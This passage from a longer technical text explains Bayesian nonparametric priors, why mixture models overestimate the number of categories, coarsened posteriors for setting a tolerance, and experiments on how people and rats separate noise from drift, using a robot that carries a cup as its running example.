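α^K × Π (N_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + n − 1)]

which depends only on the number of categories and their sizes. For example, a grouping that puts the first two of three pushes together has the same probability as one that puts the first and third together.

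### How fast new categories appear

The expected number of categories after n observations is the sum of the probabilities of a new one at each step:

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1) ≈ α log n

The Chinese restaurant process comes from the Dirichlet process, a prior that the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, note that logarithmic growth is too slow for some subjects, including linguistics, networks and population genetics. The Pitman-Yor process allows faster growth through a second parameter, σ, between 0 and 1. If the first n observations fall into K categories, the next one starts a new category with probability

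(α + σK) / (n + α)

and joins category k with probability (m_k − σ)/(n + α). The expected number of categories then grows in proportion to n^σ.

| Observations | Expected categories, Chinese restaurant (α = 1) | Expected categories, Pitman-Yor (α = 1, σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 224 |

De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, explain how Pitman-Yor differs from the Chinese restaurant rule. Pitman-Yor moves σ from the weight of each existing category to the weight of a new one, so each new category makes another more likely. Under the Chinese restaurant rule, for a given α, the probability of a new category depends only on the number of observations. After ten pushes with α = 1, it is 1/11 whether the pushes were all alike or all different.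 Under Pitman-Yor with the same α and σ = 0.5, it is 14 per cent if they were all alike and 55 per cent if they were all different.

De Blasi and colleagues find it too restrictive for a prior to ignore how varied the data have been, as the Chinese restaurant process does. That process also builds in a confident guess about the number of categories. In one of their examples, the Chinese restaurant process and a Pitman-Yor process with σ = 0.73 both lead the agent to expect 25 categories among 50 observations, but the standard deviation is about 3 under the first and about 8 under the second. *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (2008) studies another process, under which the number of categories grows as the square root of the number of observations. An agent that uses any of these priors therefore assumes something in advance about how often new categories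 will appear.

### One surprising push

Suppose the robot measures the sideways force of each push, counting pushes to the right as positive. Pushes with the same cause vary around an average force with a variance of 1. The averages of different causes follow a standard normal distribution. Let α be 1, and suppose the first ten pushes belong to one category and average zero. The owner now pushes with force x.

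The prior odds are 1 to 10 against a new category. The robot then compares how well each explanation predicts the push. After ten observations, its uncertainty about the old category's average has a variance of 1/11, so it predicts the next push from that category with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/11. It knows nothing specific about a new category's average, so its prediction there has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two normal densities gives

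odds of a new category = (α/10) × √(6/11) × exp(5x²/24)

For a push of 3, the odds are 0.1 × 0.74 × 6.5 = 0.48, a probability of 33 per cent. For a push of 4, they are 0.1 × 0.74 × 28 = 2.07, or 67 per cent.

Only about 1 in 250 pushes from the old category would be 3 or more from zero, yet a push of 3 is still twice as likely to have come from the old category as from a new one. The prior odds favor the old category by 10 to 1, and a push of 3 isn't very probable under a new category either. Its density there is only 4.8 times its density under the old category, which is too little to overcome those odds.

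The answer depends on two numbers that someone chose before the push.

| α | Assumed noise variance | P(new category), push of 3 | P(new category), push of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 13% | 19% |

Multiplying α by ten multiplies the odds of a new cause by ten. The noise variance matters more because it appears in the exponent. For a push of 4, doubling the variance cuts the odds almost ninefold, and halving it raises them about 300-fold. A robot that underestimates the ordinary variation in the owner's pushes will therefore keep adding new causes, even with a small α.

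The robot can learn α instead of fixing it. Suppose it considers 0.1, 1 and 10 equally likely at first. Ten pushes in a single category are much more probable under a small α, so they shift most of the probability to 0.1. The chance that a push of 4 belongs to a new category then drops from 67 to 29 per cent. Learning α with a suitable prior can also prevent a long-run error. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* that, with α fixed, this same model eventually rules out a single category even when there is only one.

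The threshold also rises with experience. After ten pushes that average zero, a new category becomes more probable than the old one at a force of about 3.5. After 100 such pushes the threshold is 4.5, and after 1,000 it is 5.4. This is reasonable if new causes become rarer over time, but it makes an experienced robot slow to notice a new cause that appears late.

### When early assignments are wrong

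Suppose the owner follows the first ten pushes with five pushes of exactly 3, and the robot permanently assigns each one to the most probable category. The first of these joins the old category because the probability of a new one is only 33 per cent. That raises the old category's count and moves its average towards 3, so the probability of a new category falls to 19 per cent for the second push and 11 per cent for the third. The robot never opens a new category, even though a grouping that gives the five pushes their own category is about six times as probable as one that puts all fifteen together.

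The order of events also affects this robot, although it should not. If the first surprising push had been a 4, the robot would have opened a new category, and a push of 3 immediately afterwards would have had a 72 per cent probability of belonging to it.

Gershman and Blei describe a common remedy, Gibbs sampling. Because the order of the pushes doesn't affect a grouping's probability, the robot can treat any push as the latest one. It removes the push from its category, calculates the probability of each possible category given all the other pushes, and draws a new assignment from those probabilities. It does this for each push in turn and goes through the whole record many times. In the long run, it visits each grouping in proportion to its posterior probability.

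If the sampler starts with all fifteen pushes in one category, it has a 5 per cent chance of moving the first push of 3 into a category of its own. If it does, the next push of 3 has a 28 per cent chance of joining the first, and if that one joins, the one after has a 65 per cent chance. The sampler has to pass through improbable groupings to reach a better one, so the correction can take many rounds. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026), in *CliPS*, follow the usual practice of discarding the early rounds, which still reflect the starting point. Gershman and Blei warn that it is hard to tell when a sampler has run long enough.

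Even a long run may not settle on one answer. Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo (2025), in *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models*, point out that the posterior often has several separate peaks, each a different way to group the data. Their method picks a representative grouping for each peak and can test whether a particular grouping, such as one with everything in a single category, is still plausible.

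To make such corrections, the robot must keep a record of individual pushes, because it can't remove a push from a category if it stores only the category's count and average.

### Features that combine

The Chinese restaurant process assigns each observation to exactly one category, which is awkward when several things can be true of it at once. A cup may be full, tilted and near the laptop, and ten such features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A robot that treated each combination as a separate category would learn nothing about full, level cups from full, tilted ones.

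The Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, lets each observation have any number of features. If each observation is a trip, a feature present on h of the earlier trips appears on trip i with probability h/i. The number of new features on trip i follows a Poisson distribution with mean α/i. With α = 1, a feature present on four of the first ten trips has a probability of 4/11 on the eleventh, and the chance of at least one new feature is about 9 per cent. The expected total number of features grows as α log n over n trips.

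Gershman and Blei used this prior to estimate how many abilities underlie the scores of 234 people on 13 reasoning tasks. The posterior favoured roughly four to seven factors, and the first factor closely matched the general intelligence factor from classical methods. They do not consider the result conclusive evidence against a single general intelligence.

### Hidden states that persist

Neither of these processes uses the order of observations. The Chinese restaurant process treats the earlier record, with pushes on the first ten trips and none on the next ten, the same as a record with those pushes scattered at random across all twenty. A hidden Markov model can distinguish these records. It assumes the world is always in a hidden state, such as "owner working at the table", which determines the probabilities of the robot's observations and of the next state.

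The infinite hidden Markov model has no limit on the number of states. Its prior first gives every state an overall popularity by repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1. The first state gets a random part of the stick, the second gets a random part of what remains, and so on without end. At one common setting, the average lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the model has left state s a total of n_s times, and went to state j on n_sj of them, the probability that it goes to j next is

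(n_sj + α × popularity of j) / (n_s + α)

Sharing the popularities lets the model reuse what it has learned. Suppose α is 1 and the world has left state s ten times but has never gone from there to state 3. If state 3 has a popularity of 0.25, the probability of going there next from s is 0.25/11, or about 2 per cent. If all unused states have a combined popularity of 0.125, the probability of entering one of them is about 1 per cent. Without shared popularities, each state would have its own separate set of successors, and the model would treat a state reached by a different route as a new one.

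### An agent with an unlimited number of states

*The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009) added actions and rewards to this model. In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it chooses actions using the observations and rewards it has received. A designer usually tells it how many states there are. In the infinite version, the agent starts with a few states and adds more as its experience requires.

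The agent holds ten sampled models and, after each step, gives more weight to those that predicted well. New experience can make all ten improbable, so the agent periodically draws ten new models using its entire history, and these can have more states than the old ones. In a later version, *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2012) combines all the states the agent has not visited into a single catch-all state for planning. This state is a version of "none of the above" with definite predictions, which are the prior's averages.

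One experiment used a corridor of six positions in which only the two ends looked different. At first the agent distinguished only the ends and treated the middle as a single state. It later inferred all six positions from the number of steps it took to reach the goal. In a second corridor, the path split into identical upper and lower branches. The agent never gave the two branches separate states, because the distinction would not have improved its predictions. It learned to act optimally in both corridors.

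Another experiment tested whether the agent would expand its model when the world changed. One of three doors hid a small reward and the other two hid tigers. For the first 100 episodes, the reward was never behind the third door, and the agent learned not to open it. When the reward began to appear there too, the agent's results dipped and then recovered. In the 2012 version of the experiment, the number of states in its model also rose.

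Doshi-Velez then compared the agent with one that used the same kind of sampling but knew the true number of states.

| Problem | True states | States inferred | Reward, infinite model | Reward, true number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.4 | 6,508 | 7,267 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.4 | −13 | −51 |
| Dialogue | 51 | 2 | −1,009 | −1,326 |

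The agent usually inferred far fewer states than the problem contained, but it did worse than its rival only on the network problem. With limited data, a coarse ontology that the agent can estimate well may be more useful than the correct one. The 51 states of the dialogue problem might still have mattered to an agent with more experience.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve problems with 2 to 896 states. The infinite model again matched or beat the finite one given the true number of states, although every method did poorly on the largest problems. They also used the Pitman-Yor process to build an alternative model in which each action and observation fully determined the next state. It did worse in every setting they tried, which surprised them because similar models had outperformed hidden Markov models at pure prediction. They suspect that the method for fitting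 this model needs to improve, so a prior that allows rapid growth is of little use if the agent can't find the models that are probable under it.

Later work has extended the idea. *A Non-stationary Infinite Partially-Observable Markov Decision Process* (2014) adapted it to worlds whose behaviour changes over time. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the Chinese restaurant process to search for the best input to an unknown function, so that the model can treat regions where the function behaves differently as separate regimes.

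Other papers have changed what the model can add. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes the world with a set of variables and allows new ones when the agent moves to a new task. Adding a variable is a larger step than adding a state, because one new yes-or-no variable can double the number of possible states. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) instead keeps the sets of states, actions and observations finite and uses a language model for prior knowledge about how the world works.

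### What these priors leave fixed

A nonparametric prior leaves the number of categories open but fixes the form of each one. In the worked example, the robot can add only normal distributions with a variance of 1. Suppose the owner pushes harder the fuller the cup is. The robot might sort the pushes into weak, medium and strong, and add finer categories as data accumulate, but it would never discover that force depends on fullness. It also couldn't use the categories to predict before a trip which kind of push to expect, because it assigns each push to a category only after feeling it.

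Gershman and Blei say that nonparametric models are not a general solution to model selection, and that comparing finite models by their Bayes factors is sometimes better. The robot could use a nonparametric prior to find that its pushes fall into two groups, and then use a Bayes factor to test whether fullness or tilt explains the difference.

The designer of an infinite POMDP must also fix some parts in advance, by listing the possible actions, observations and rewards and choosing priors for how observations and rewards depend on the state. The agent's new states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues caution against treating them as real states of the world. The farming agent of Innes and colleagues, whose barley came up deformed, could use such a model to add a hidden state for infected fields. It could then predict which harvests would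 fail, but it couldn't apply a fungicide that was missing from its list of actions.

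## Why flexible models add too many categories, and how to set a tolerance

A model with a nonparametric prior can estimate how many kinds of push there are, but it tends to find too many. Some of the excess comes from the prior, and statisticians know how to remove it. The rest comes from small errors in the assumed form of the categories or the noise, and this part grows with more data.

### One cause, several categories

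Miller and Harrison study the simplest case, in which all the pushes have one cause and their forces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot uses the model from the worked example above, with the Chinese restaurant process as its prior and α fixed at 1. The form of its categories is exactly right, and the correct answer is a single category.

The prior makes a grouping that moves one particular push into its own category n − 1 times less probable than the grouping that keeps all n pushes together. But any of the n pushes could be the one moved, so the n groupings that split off a single push together have about the same prior probability as the single category, however large n is.

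The data do little to rule them out. The old category predicts the next push with a variance close to 1, and a new category predicts it with a variance of 2. Even a push of exactly zero, which fits the old category best, is only √2 times less probable under a new one. The splits therefore have combined odds of at least 1/√2, or 0.71, against the single category, which limits its posterior probability to 0.59. Miller and Harrison count only half of these splits, which is enough for their proof and gives a limit of

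1 / (1 + 1/(2√2)) ≈ 0.74

A more detailed argument lowers the limit to zero. Pushes far from zero fit better in a category of their own and others fit worse, but these gains and losses average out over all pushes. Splitting off single pushes therefore adds about 1 to the odds against a single category, pairs add about 1/2, and groups of three add about 1/3. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the probability of a single category goes to zero. It falls slowly, because the first 100 terms add up to only 5.2, which would keep the probability below about 16 per cent.

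The extra categories may contain very few pushes, so they hardly affect the robot's predictions. Miller and Harrison note that models of this kind still converge on the right distribution of the data. The extra categories become harmful when the robot treats each one as something its owner cares about.

Choosing a different nonparametric prior does not solve the problem. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the result from the Chinese restaurant and Pitman-Yor processes to a wider family of priors, including some with a fixed maximum number of categories.

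### Repairing the prior

One fix is to learn α from the data, since the odds of each split are proportional to it. If α has an exponential prior with mean 1, its average falls to about 0.12 after 1,000 pushes in a single category and about 0.07 after a million. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues cite a proof by Ascolani and colleagues that a prior on α makes the posterior settle on the true number of categories as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the model has the right form for the categories. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) write in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* that it is unclear whether the result covers normal distributions in several dimensions with unknown covariances, the most common choice for clustering.

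Another repair is to put a prior directly on the number of categories in the world, so that this number no longer grows with the data. Miller and Harrison recommend this approach, which is also consistent if the categories have the right form. A third option is to merge very small categories after fitting the model. Alamichel and colleagues prove that a merging procedure designed for the Dirichlet process also works for other priors, but their result also assumes categories of the right form.

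The prior on α can cause a different failure when the agent wants to learn a distribution and not to count categories. In *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026), the agent uses a Dirichlet process directly as its prior for the distribution of some continuous measurements, without assuming that each category produces a spread of values. It begins with a guess H about the distribution. After N measurements, its estimate is

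α/(α + N) × H + N/(α + N) × observed frequencies

so α is the number of observations that the guess is worth. A Dirichlet process predicts that exact values will recur, but continuous measurements never repeat exactly. The agent takes the lack of repeats as evidence that α is large, and therefore gives more weight to its guess.

The result depends on how much prior probability the agent gives to very large values of α. If that probability falls off quickly, as in a half-normal prior, α grows only as √N and the estimate converges on the truth. With an exponential prior of mean 1, α grows to about 0.47N, so the guess keeps 32 per cent of the weight however much data the agent collects. With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a much heavier tail, α grows as about N²/4. After 1,000 measurements the guess has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and in the limit the agent ignores the data. Linero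 notes that mixture models like the robot's do not have this problem, so the example is not evidence against learning α to count categories.

### When the categories have slightly the wrong form

All of these repairs assume that the robot knows the form of each category. Real pushes from one cause are unlikely to follow a normal distribution exactly. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, show what happens to a model with a prior on the number of categories when their form is even slightly wrong. For every finite number k,

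P(k categories | n observations) → 0 as n → ∞

The posterior doesn't settle on a number that is somewhat too high. It keeps moving to higher numbers as data arrive.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the model must be able to approximate the true distribution as closely as desired by adding categories, and its prior must give some probability to these close approximations. Second, the family of categories must meet three requirements. Similar parameters must give similar distributions, different finite mixtures must produce different distributions, and a category's distribution must become either extremely flat or extremely peaked as its parameters approach extreme values. Normal distributions with unknown means and variances meet these three requirements.

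Cai and colleagues prove this in two steps. They first use a standard theorem to show that the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one. They then show that mixtures of at most k categories cannot get arbitrarily close to it. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to the true distribution, which would then itself be a mixture of at most k categories. But the true distribution is not a finite mixture of this form, so all such mixtures stay at least some minimum distance from it. Once the posterior has concentrated within that distance of the true distribution, it leaves almost no probability for k or fewer categories.

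A rough calculation with BIC shows how soon this matters. Suppose the pushes from one cause are slightly skewed, so that the best normal distribution misses the true one by 0.01 nats per push, and a mixture of two normal distributions removes nearly all of this misfit. The second category adds three parameters, which BIC penalizes by 1.5 log n. With 100 pushes, it improves the log likelihood by about 1 nat, less than the penalty of 6.9, so the robot keeps one category. After about 1,040 pushes, the improvement exceeds the penalty and the robot adds a false category. A better approximation delays this error but doesn't prevent it. If the misfit were only 0.001 nats per push, the robot would add the false category after about 14,000 pushes.

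Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When they drew data from two normal distributions and replaced 1 per cent with draws from a different kind of distribution, the inferred number of categories rose with sample size. They also analysed gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the method worked, but with more cells it found more and more types. In data from 203 samples of human lung tissue, the model again found the accepted number in the smallest subsets and exceeded it in larger ones.

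Capping the number of categories doesn't help much, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. But the extra categories aren't always a serious problem in practice. Chaumeny and colleagues found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of categories only to a limited degree when the assumed form of the categories was right. When it was wrong, the excess could be considerable, though the results were often still interpretable.

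### Errors in the noise model

An agent can also acquire false concepts when its categories or variables are adequate but its assumptions about noise are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The best prediction of y is always zero, and the simplest model in the agent's hypothesis space makes that prediction. The agent's only mistake is assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

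The points at zero lie exactly on the correct line, but when they are included, the posterior moves to ever more complicated models as data accumulate, and these models predict y badly. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, the fitted curve had clear wiggles. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious trouble with the full data. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

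The simplest model here is already as close to the true distribution as any single model in the space, whereas in the theorem by Cai and colleagues, more categories or variables are needed to approximate the truth. But an average over many complicated models can assign the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even while its predictions of y get worse, so an agent that judged itself only by surprisal would think it was doing well.

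Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well different values predict each observation from the earlier ones. It chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example and restored good predictions. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not reduce the influence of the data nearly enough. Grünwald and van Ommen built their example to show what can go wrong and leave open how often real data behave this way.

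Incorrect assumptions about correlation can have a similar effect. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues, 2025) considers data in which each observation is a whole curve, such as the force of one push measured at 64 moments. Many models treat the errors at those moments as independent, although neighbouring measurements usually err in the same direction. Suppose a single disturbance makes all 64 readings half a standard deviation too high. Counted once, this error adds 0.125 nats of surprisal, but a model that assumes independence counts it 64 times and adds 8 nats, which makes the push look about 3,000 times less probable under its old category.

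Iwashige and colleagues prove that as the number of measurements per curve grows, a model that assumes independent errors can become infinitely more likely to open a new category than one that models the errors correctly. They also simulated 80 curves from two categories. When the errors were correlated, models that assumed independence greatly overestimated the number of categories, with either a Chinese restaurant process or a Pitman-Yor process as the prior. Models that learned the correlation found close to two categories with either prior. A robot should therefore check its noise model before it changes its prior on the number of categories. But to fix the noise model, it has to know which assumption is wrong, and Cai and colleagues warn that no realistic model will be exactly right.

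### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015) propose a method for agents that expect their models to be slightly wrong. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, they imagine a set of ideal data that follows the model exactly, and treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted copy. Bayes' rule normally asks how probable each hypothesis is if the ideal data equal the observed data. Miller and Dunson ask how probable it is if the two are merely close:

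p(θ | distance between ideal and observed data < R)

Miller and Dunson call the result a coarsened posterior. The distance is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the two sets of data. They give R an exponential distribution with mean 1/c because the exact size of the corruption is unknown. They write α for c, but their α is unrelated to the concentration parameter.

The exact calculation is often difficult, but there is a simple approximation. The agent raises the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/c), which is roughly equivalent to replacing its n observations with

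n_eff = 1 / (1/n + 1/c)

If n is much smaller than c, n_eff is close to n and the agent reasons almost as usual. As n grows, n_eff approaches c but never exceeds it. The exponent shrinks as data arrive, which limits the total evidence a misfit can supply. An exponent fixed at 0.4 would only slow the accumulation of evidence, so even a small misfit would eventually lead the agent to add a category.

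Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with a coin. One hypothesis says that it is fair, and the other allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. The experimenters suspect that recording errors could shift the observed share of heads by about 0.02. A shift of δ from one half produces a relative entropy of about 2δ², and setting the average of R to this amount gives

c = 1/(2δ²) = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250

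The table shows the probability that the coin is fair, assuming both hypotheses start with a probability of one half and the share of heads is exactly as stated.

| Tosses | Effective tosses | Ordinary posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 56% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 556 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,235 | 0.00005% | 96% | 0.4% |

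With 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior treats a shift of 0.01 as conclusive evidence of a biased coin. The coarsened posterior treats that shift as noise but still detects a shift of 0.06, though it needs more tosses to do so. After 1,000 tosses with 56 per cent heads, the probability that the coin is fair is 2 per cent under the ordinary posterior and 26 per cent under the coarsened one.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the coarsened posterior shifts gradually towards the biased-coin hypothesis as the share of heads rises, with no sharp boundary at 52 per cent. At 53 per cent heads, it still gives a fair coin a probability of about 75 per cent, even with unlimited data. The two hypotheses become equally probable only at about 53.7 per cent, because the biased-coin hypothesis also carries the usual penalty for its extra parameter.

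The same method can limit the number of categories. Miller and Dunson generated data from two skewed groups and fitted mixtures of normal distributions. The ordinary posterior added more categories as the sample grew to 10,000, while the coarsened posterior with c = 100 still favoured two. The coarsened fit matched the data less closely but showed the two groups more clearly. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* applies the approach to recurring patterns of DNA mutations, where researchers don't know the exact form of the data or the number of patterns.

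### Who sets the tolerance

The best basis for a tolerance is outside knowledge about how wrong the model might be. For a model that predicts a quantity with normal noise of standard deviation σ, Miller and Dunson suggest c = 2σ²/δ², where δ is the typical error they expect in the model's average prediction. If the force of a push has a standard deviation of 1 and the robot's designer expects errors of about 0.2, c is 50. Miller and Dunson used these values in a simulation where a slightly curved relationship led the ordinary posterior to include irrelevant variables. The coarsened posterior favoured the correct number of variables, but they admit they "cheated" by using the true curve to choose δ.

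When nobody knows the size of the error, the agent can try several tolerances and see which conclusions stay the same. Miller and Dunson did this with the weights of 2,379 newborn babies and 71 possible predictors. The ordinary posterior included about ten predictors. With a tolerance of roughly 45 grams, the coarsened posterior usually included only the baby's length. At about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. For the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, values of c from 100 to 500 gave groups that matched the three or four visible in a plot, while the ordinary posterior split them into many small ones.

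Sometimes the choice of c barely affects the answer. In a simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous four, any c from 100 to 1,200 put most of the probability on the correct number, four. The newborn data have no such range, so whoever uses the model has to decide whether a difference of 20 grams matters.

Miller and Dunson would like to infer c from the data but have no method for it. This is hard because a misfit of 0.01 nats per push could come from the skewed pushes of one cause or from a small second cause. If the robot's model cannot represent skewness, it may be unable to tell which. The agent should choose its tolerance before seeing which concepts it would keep, or report the results for a range of tolerances.

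### What a tolerance can hide

Limiting the evidence from misfit also limits the evidence for real concepts. In the earlier example, fullness improved the robot's predictions by about 0.048 nats per trip. With c = 100, the total gain can never exceed 4.8 nats, and the BIC penalty at that effective sample size is 2.3 nats. If the robot found fullness by searching through 100 variables, it also subtracts 4.6 nats for the search. The net gain then never exceeds −2.1 nats, however many trips the robot makes, so it never adds the variable. Without the tolerance, about 150 trips would have been enough to add it.

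Rare categories are especially easy to miss because the tolerance applies to the average misfit over all observations. Suppose the robot's model treats very hard pushes as accidents that occur on 1 trip in 10,000, but they actually occur on 1 trip in 1,000 because the owner shoves the arm away whenever a child reaches for the hot cup. After a million trips, the robot has felt about 1,000 such pushes instead of the expected 100, and the ordinary evidence for a second cause is about 1,400 nats. But the average misfit is only 0.0014 nats per trip. With c = 1,250, the coarsened evidence is 1.75 nats, less than the 3.6-nat penalty for one more parameter. The robot therefore still favors treating the pushes as accidents, by odds of about 6 to 1.

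At those odds, the robot should still allow for a second cause if missing it is more than six times as bad as adding a false one. But further pushes will barely change the odds, so a robot that waits for near certainty will never respond.

Applying the tolerance separately to the situations that matter most may work better. Suppose the robot records whether a child is in the room, and a child is there on 1 trip in 100. The hard pushes then occur on 1 in 10 of those trips. The misfit on those trips is about 0.6 nats per trip, so ten of them add up to about 6 nats, well above the penalty for adding another parameter.

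## Noise, drift or a new cause: models and experiments with people and animals

An agent with a tolerance ignores small misfits, but it still assumes that old observations stay relevant. If the owner's wishes drift, last month's pushes can mislead the robot, so it should give recent pushes more weight. If the pushes are only noisy, it should average over as many as possible. Animals and people face the same problem, and psychologists have tested how both deal with it.

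### An early program for concept drift

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, pointed out that any failed prediction may be noise or the first sign of concept drift, a change in the rule that links features to outcomes. Their program, STAGGER, learns to separate positive from negative examples and gives each feature two weights:

LS = P(feature present | positive) / P(feature present | negative)

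LN = P(feature absent | positive) / P(feature absent | negative)

It classifies a new example by multiplying the prior odds by LS for every feature present and by LN for every feature absent. In the earlier record of 100 trips, the cup was full on 16 of the 20 trips with errors and 34 of the 80 without. If errors are the positive examples, fullness has an LS of 0.80/0.425, or 1.9, and an LN of 0.20/0.575, or 0.35. The prior odds of an error are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A full cup raises them to 0.47 and an empty one lowers them to 0.09.

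STAGGER also builds new features when it makes mistakes. After a false alarm it joins two features with "and", and after a miss it joins two with "or". It keeps the new feature only if that feature predicts better than its parts did. If the new feature later falls below that standard, STAGGER restores the stored parts and resumes the search. An occasional error shifts the weights only slightly, but a lasting change eventually forces a revision.

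Schlimmer and Granger tested their program, STAGGER, by changing the definition of a concept from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Accuracy fell after each change and then recovered, but recovery took longer when the program had trained more than four times as long on each definition. Animals also find well-practised lessons harder to revise. Revising slowly makes sense if long success means that the rule rarely changes, but STAGGER does not estimate how often rules change.

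### Why noise and drift call for opposite responses

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, makes the trade-off exact. Suppose the average force of the owner's pushes drifts between trips by a random amount with variance v, and each push varies around the current average with variance s. The robot's estimate of the average is m, and its uncertainty about that estimate has variance w. After a push of force o, the filter calculates

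k = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new m = m + k(o − m)

new w = (1 − k)(w + v)

The number k, called the Kalman gain or learning rate, is the fraction of the prediction error that the robot adds to its estimate. Drift raises k because it makes old pushes less relevant, and noise lowers k because it makes each new push less informative.

The table shows two ways to interpret a push of 4 when the robot expected 0.

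| Interpretation | w | v | s | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mostly drift | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Both rows predict the push with the same total variance, 10, so the push is equally surprising under each. The robot therefore can't use the push's size to choose between the rows, even though they lead to very different estimates.

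### Estimating noise and drift together

The filter takes v and s as given, but a real learner has to infer them. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, call v volatility and s stochasticity. Both make outcomes more variable, but drift makes neighbouring outcomes more correlated, while noise makes them less so. If v and s are constant, the change from one push to the next has variance v + 2s, and successive changes have a covariance of −s. A learner can therefore estimate both from a long enough record.

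In Piray and Daw's model, v and s can change too. The learner keeps a set of joint guesses at their values, runs a Kalman filter for each guess, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict well. About 100 guesses are usually enough.

The model predicts that damage to a learner's ability to estimate either noise or drift will reverse one of its normal responses. A learner that cannot estimate noise, and treats it as small and constant, attributes every surprise to drift, so it raises its learning rate when outcomes become noisier instead of lowering it. A learner that cannot estimate drift makes the opposite mistake and learns more slowly when the world changes faster. An observer could easily misidentify which ability is damaged.

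Piray and Daw found this reversal in older experiments on rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats. After the experimenters changed what a light predicted, healthy rats learned faster, but damaged rats learned more slowly than damaged rats that had seen no change. The model reproduces this if the damage prevents rats from estimating drift. Piray and Daw fitted the explanation to existing results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. It also concerns where a brain might do the calculation, which is irrelevant to how a robot should set its learning rate.

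The model also accounts for two findings that had seemed to conflict. Rats trained with a consistent shock learn faster after the shock is unexpectedly omitted a few times, which fits a rise in estimated drift. Animals rewarded on only half of trials take longer to stop responding when the rewards end, which fits a high estimate of noise.

### Whether people can tell noise from drift

Piray and Daw (2024) tested the idea directly in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. They knew that the bird moved and that wind scattered the bags, but not how much of each to expect. Each person completed four blocks of 50 trials. The table gives the learning rate that a Kalman filter would settle at if it knew the true variances.

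| | Low noise (s = 16) | High noise (s = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Low drift (v = 4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| High drift (v = 49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

In an experiment with 223 people, learning rates rose with drift and fell with noise, as they should, but were generally too high. A second experiment with 420 people replicated both effects. People also learned faster after two errors in the same direction and more slowly after two in opposite directions, which suggests that they used the similarity of consecutive outcomes as a cue.

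Participants varied a lot around these averages. In the first experiment, almost 30 per cent responded to noise in the wrong direction, and 35 per cent did so for drift. In the larger experiment, people who made either mistake did significantly worse at the task.

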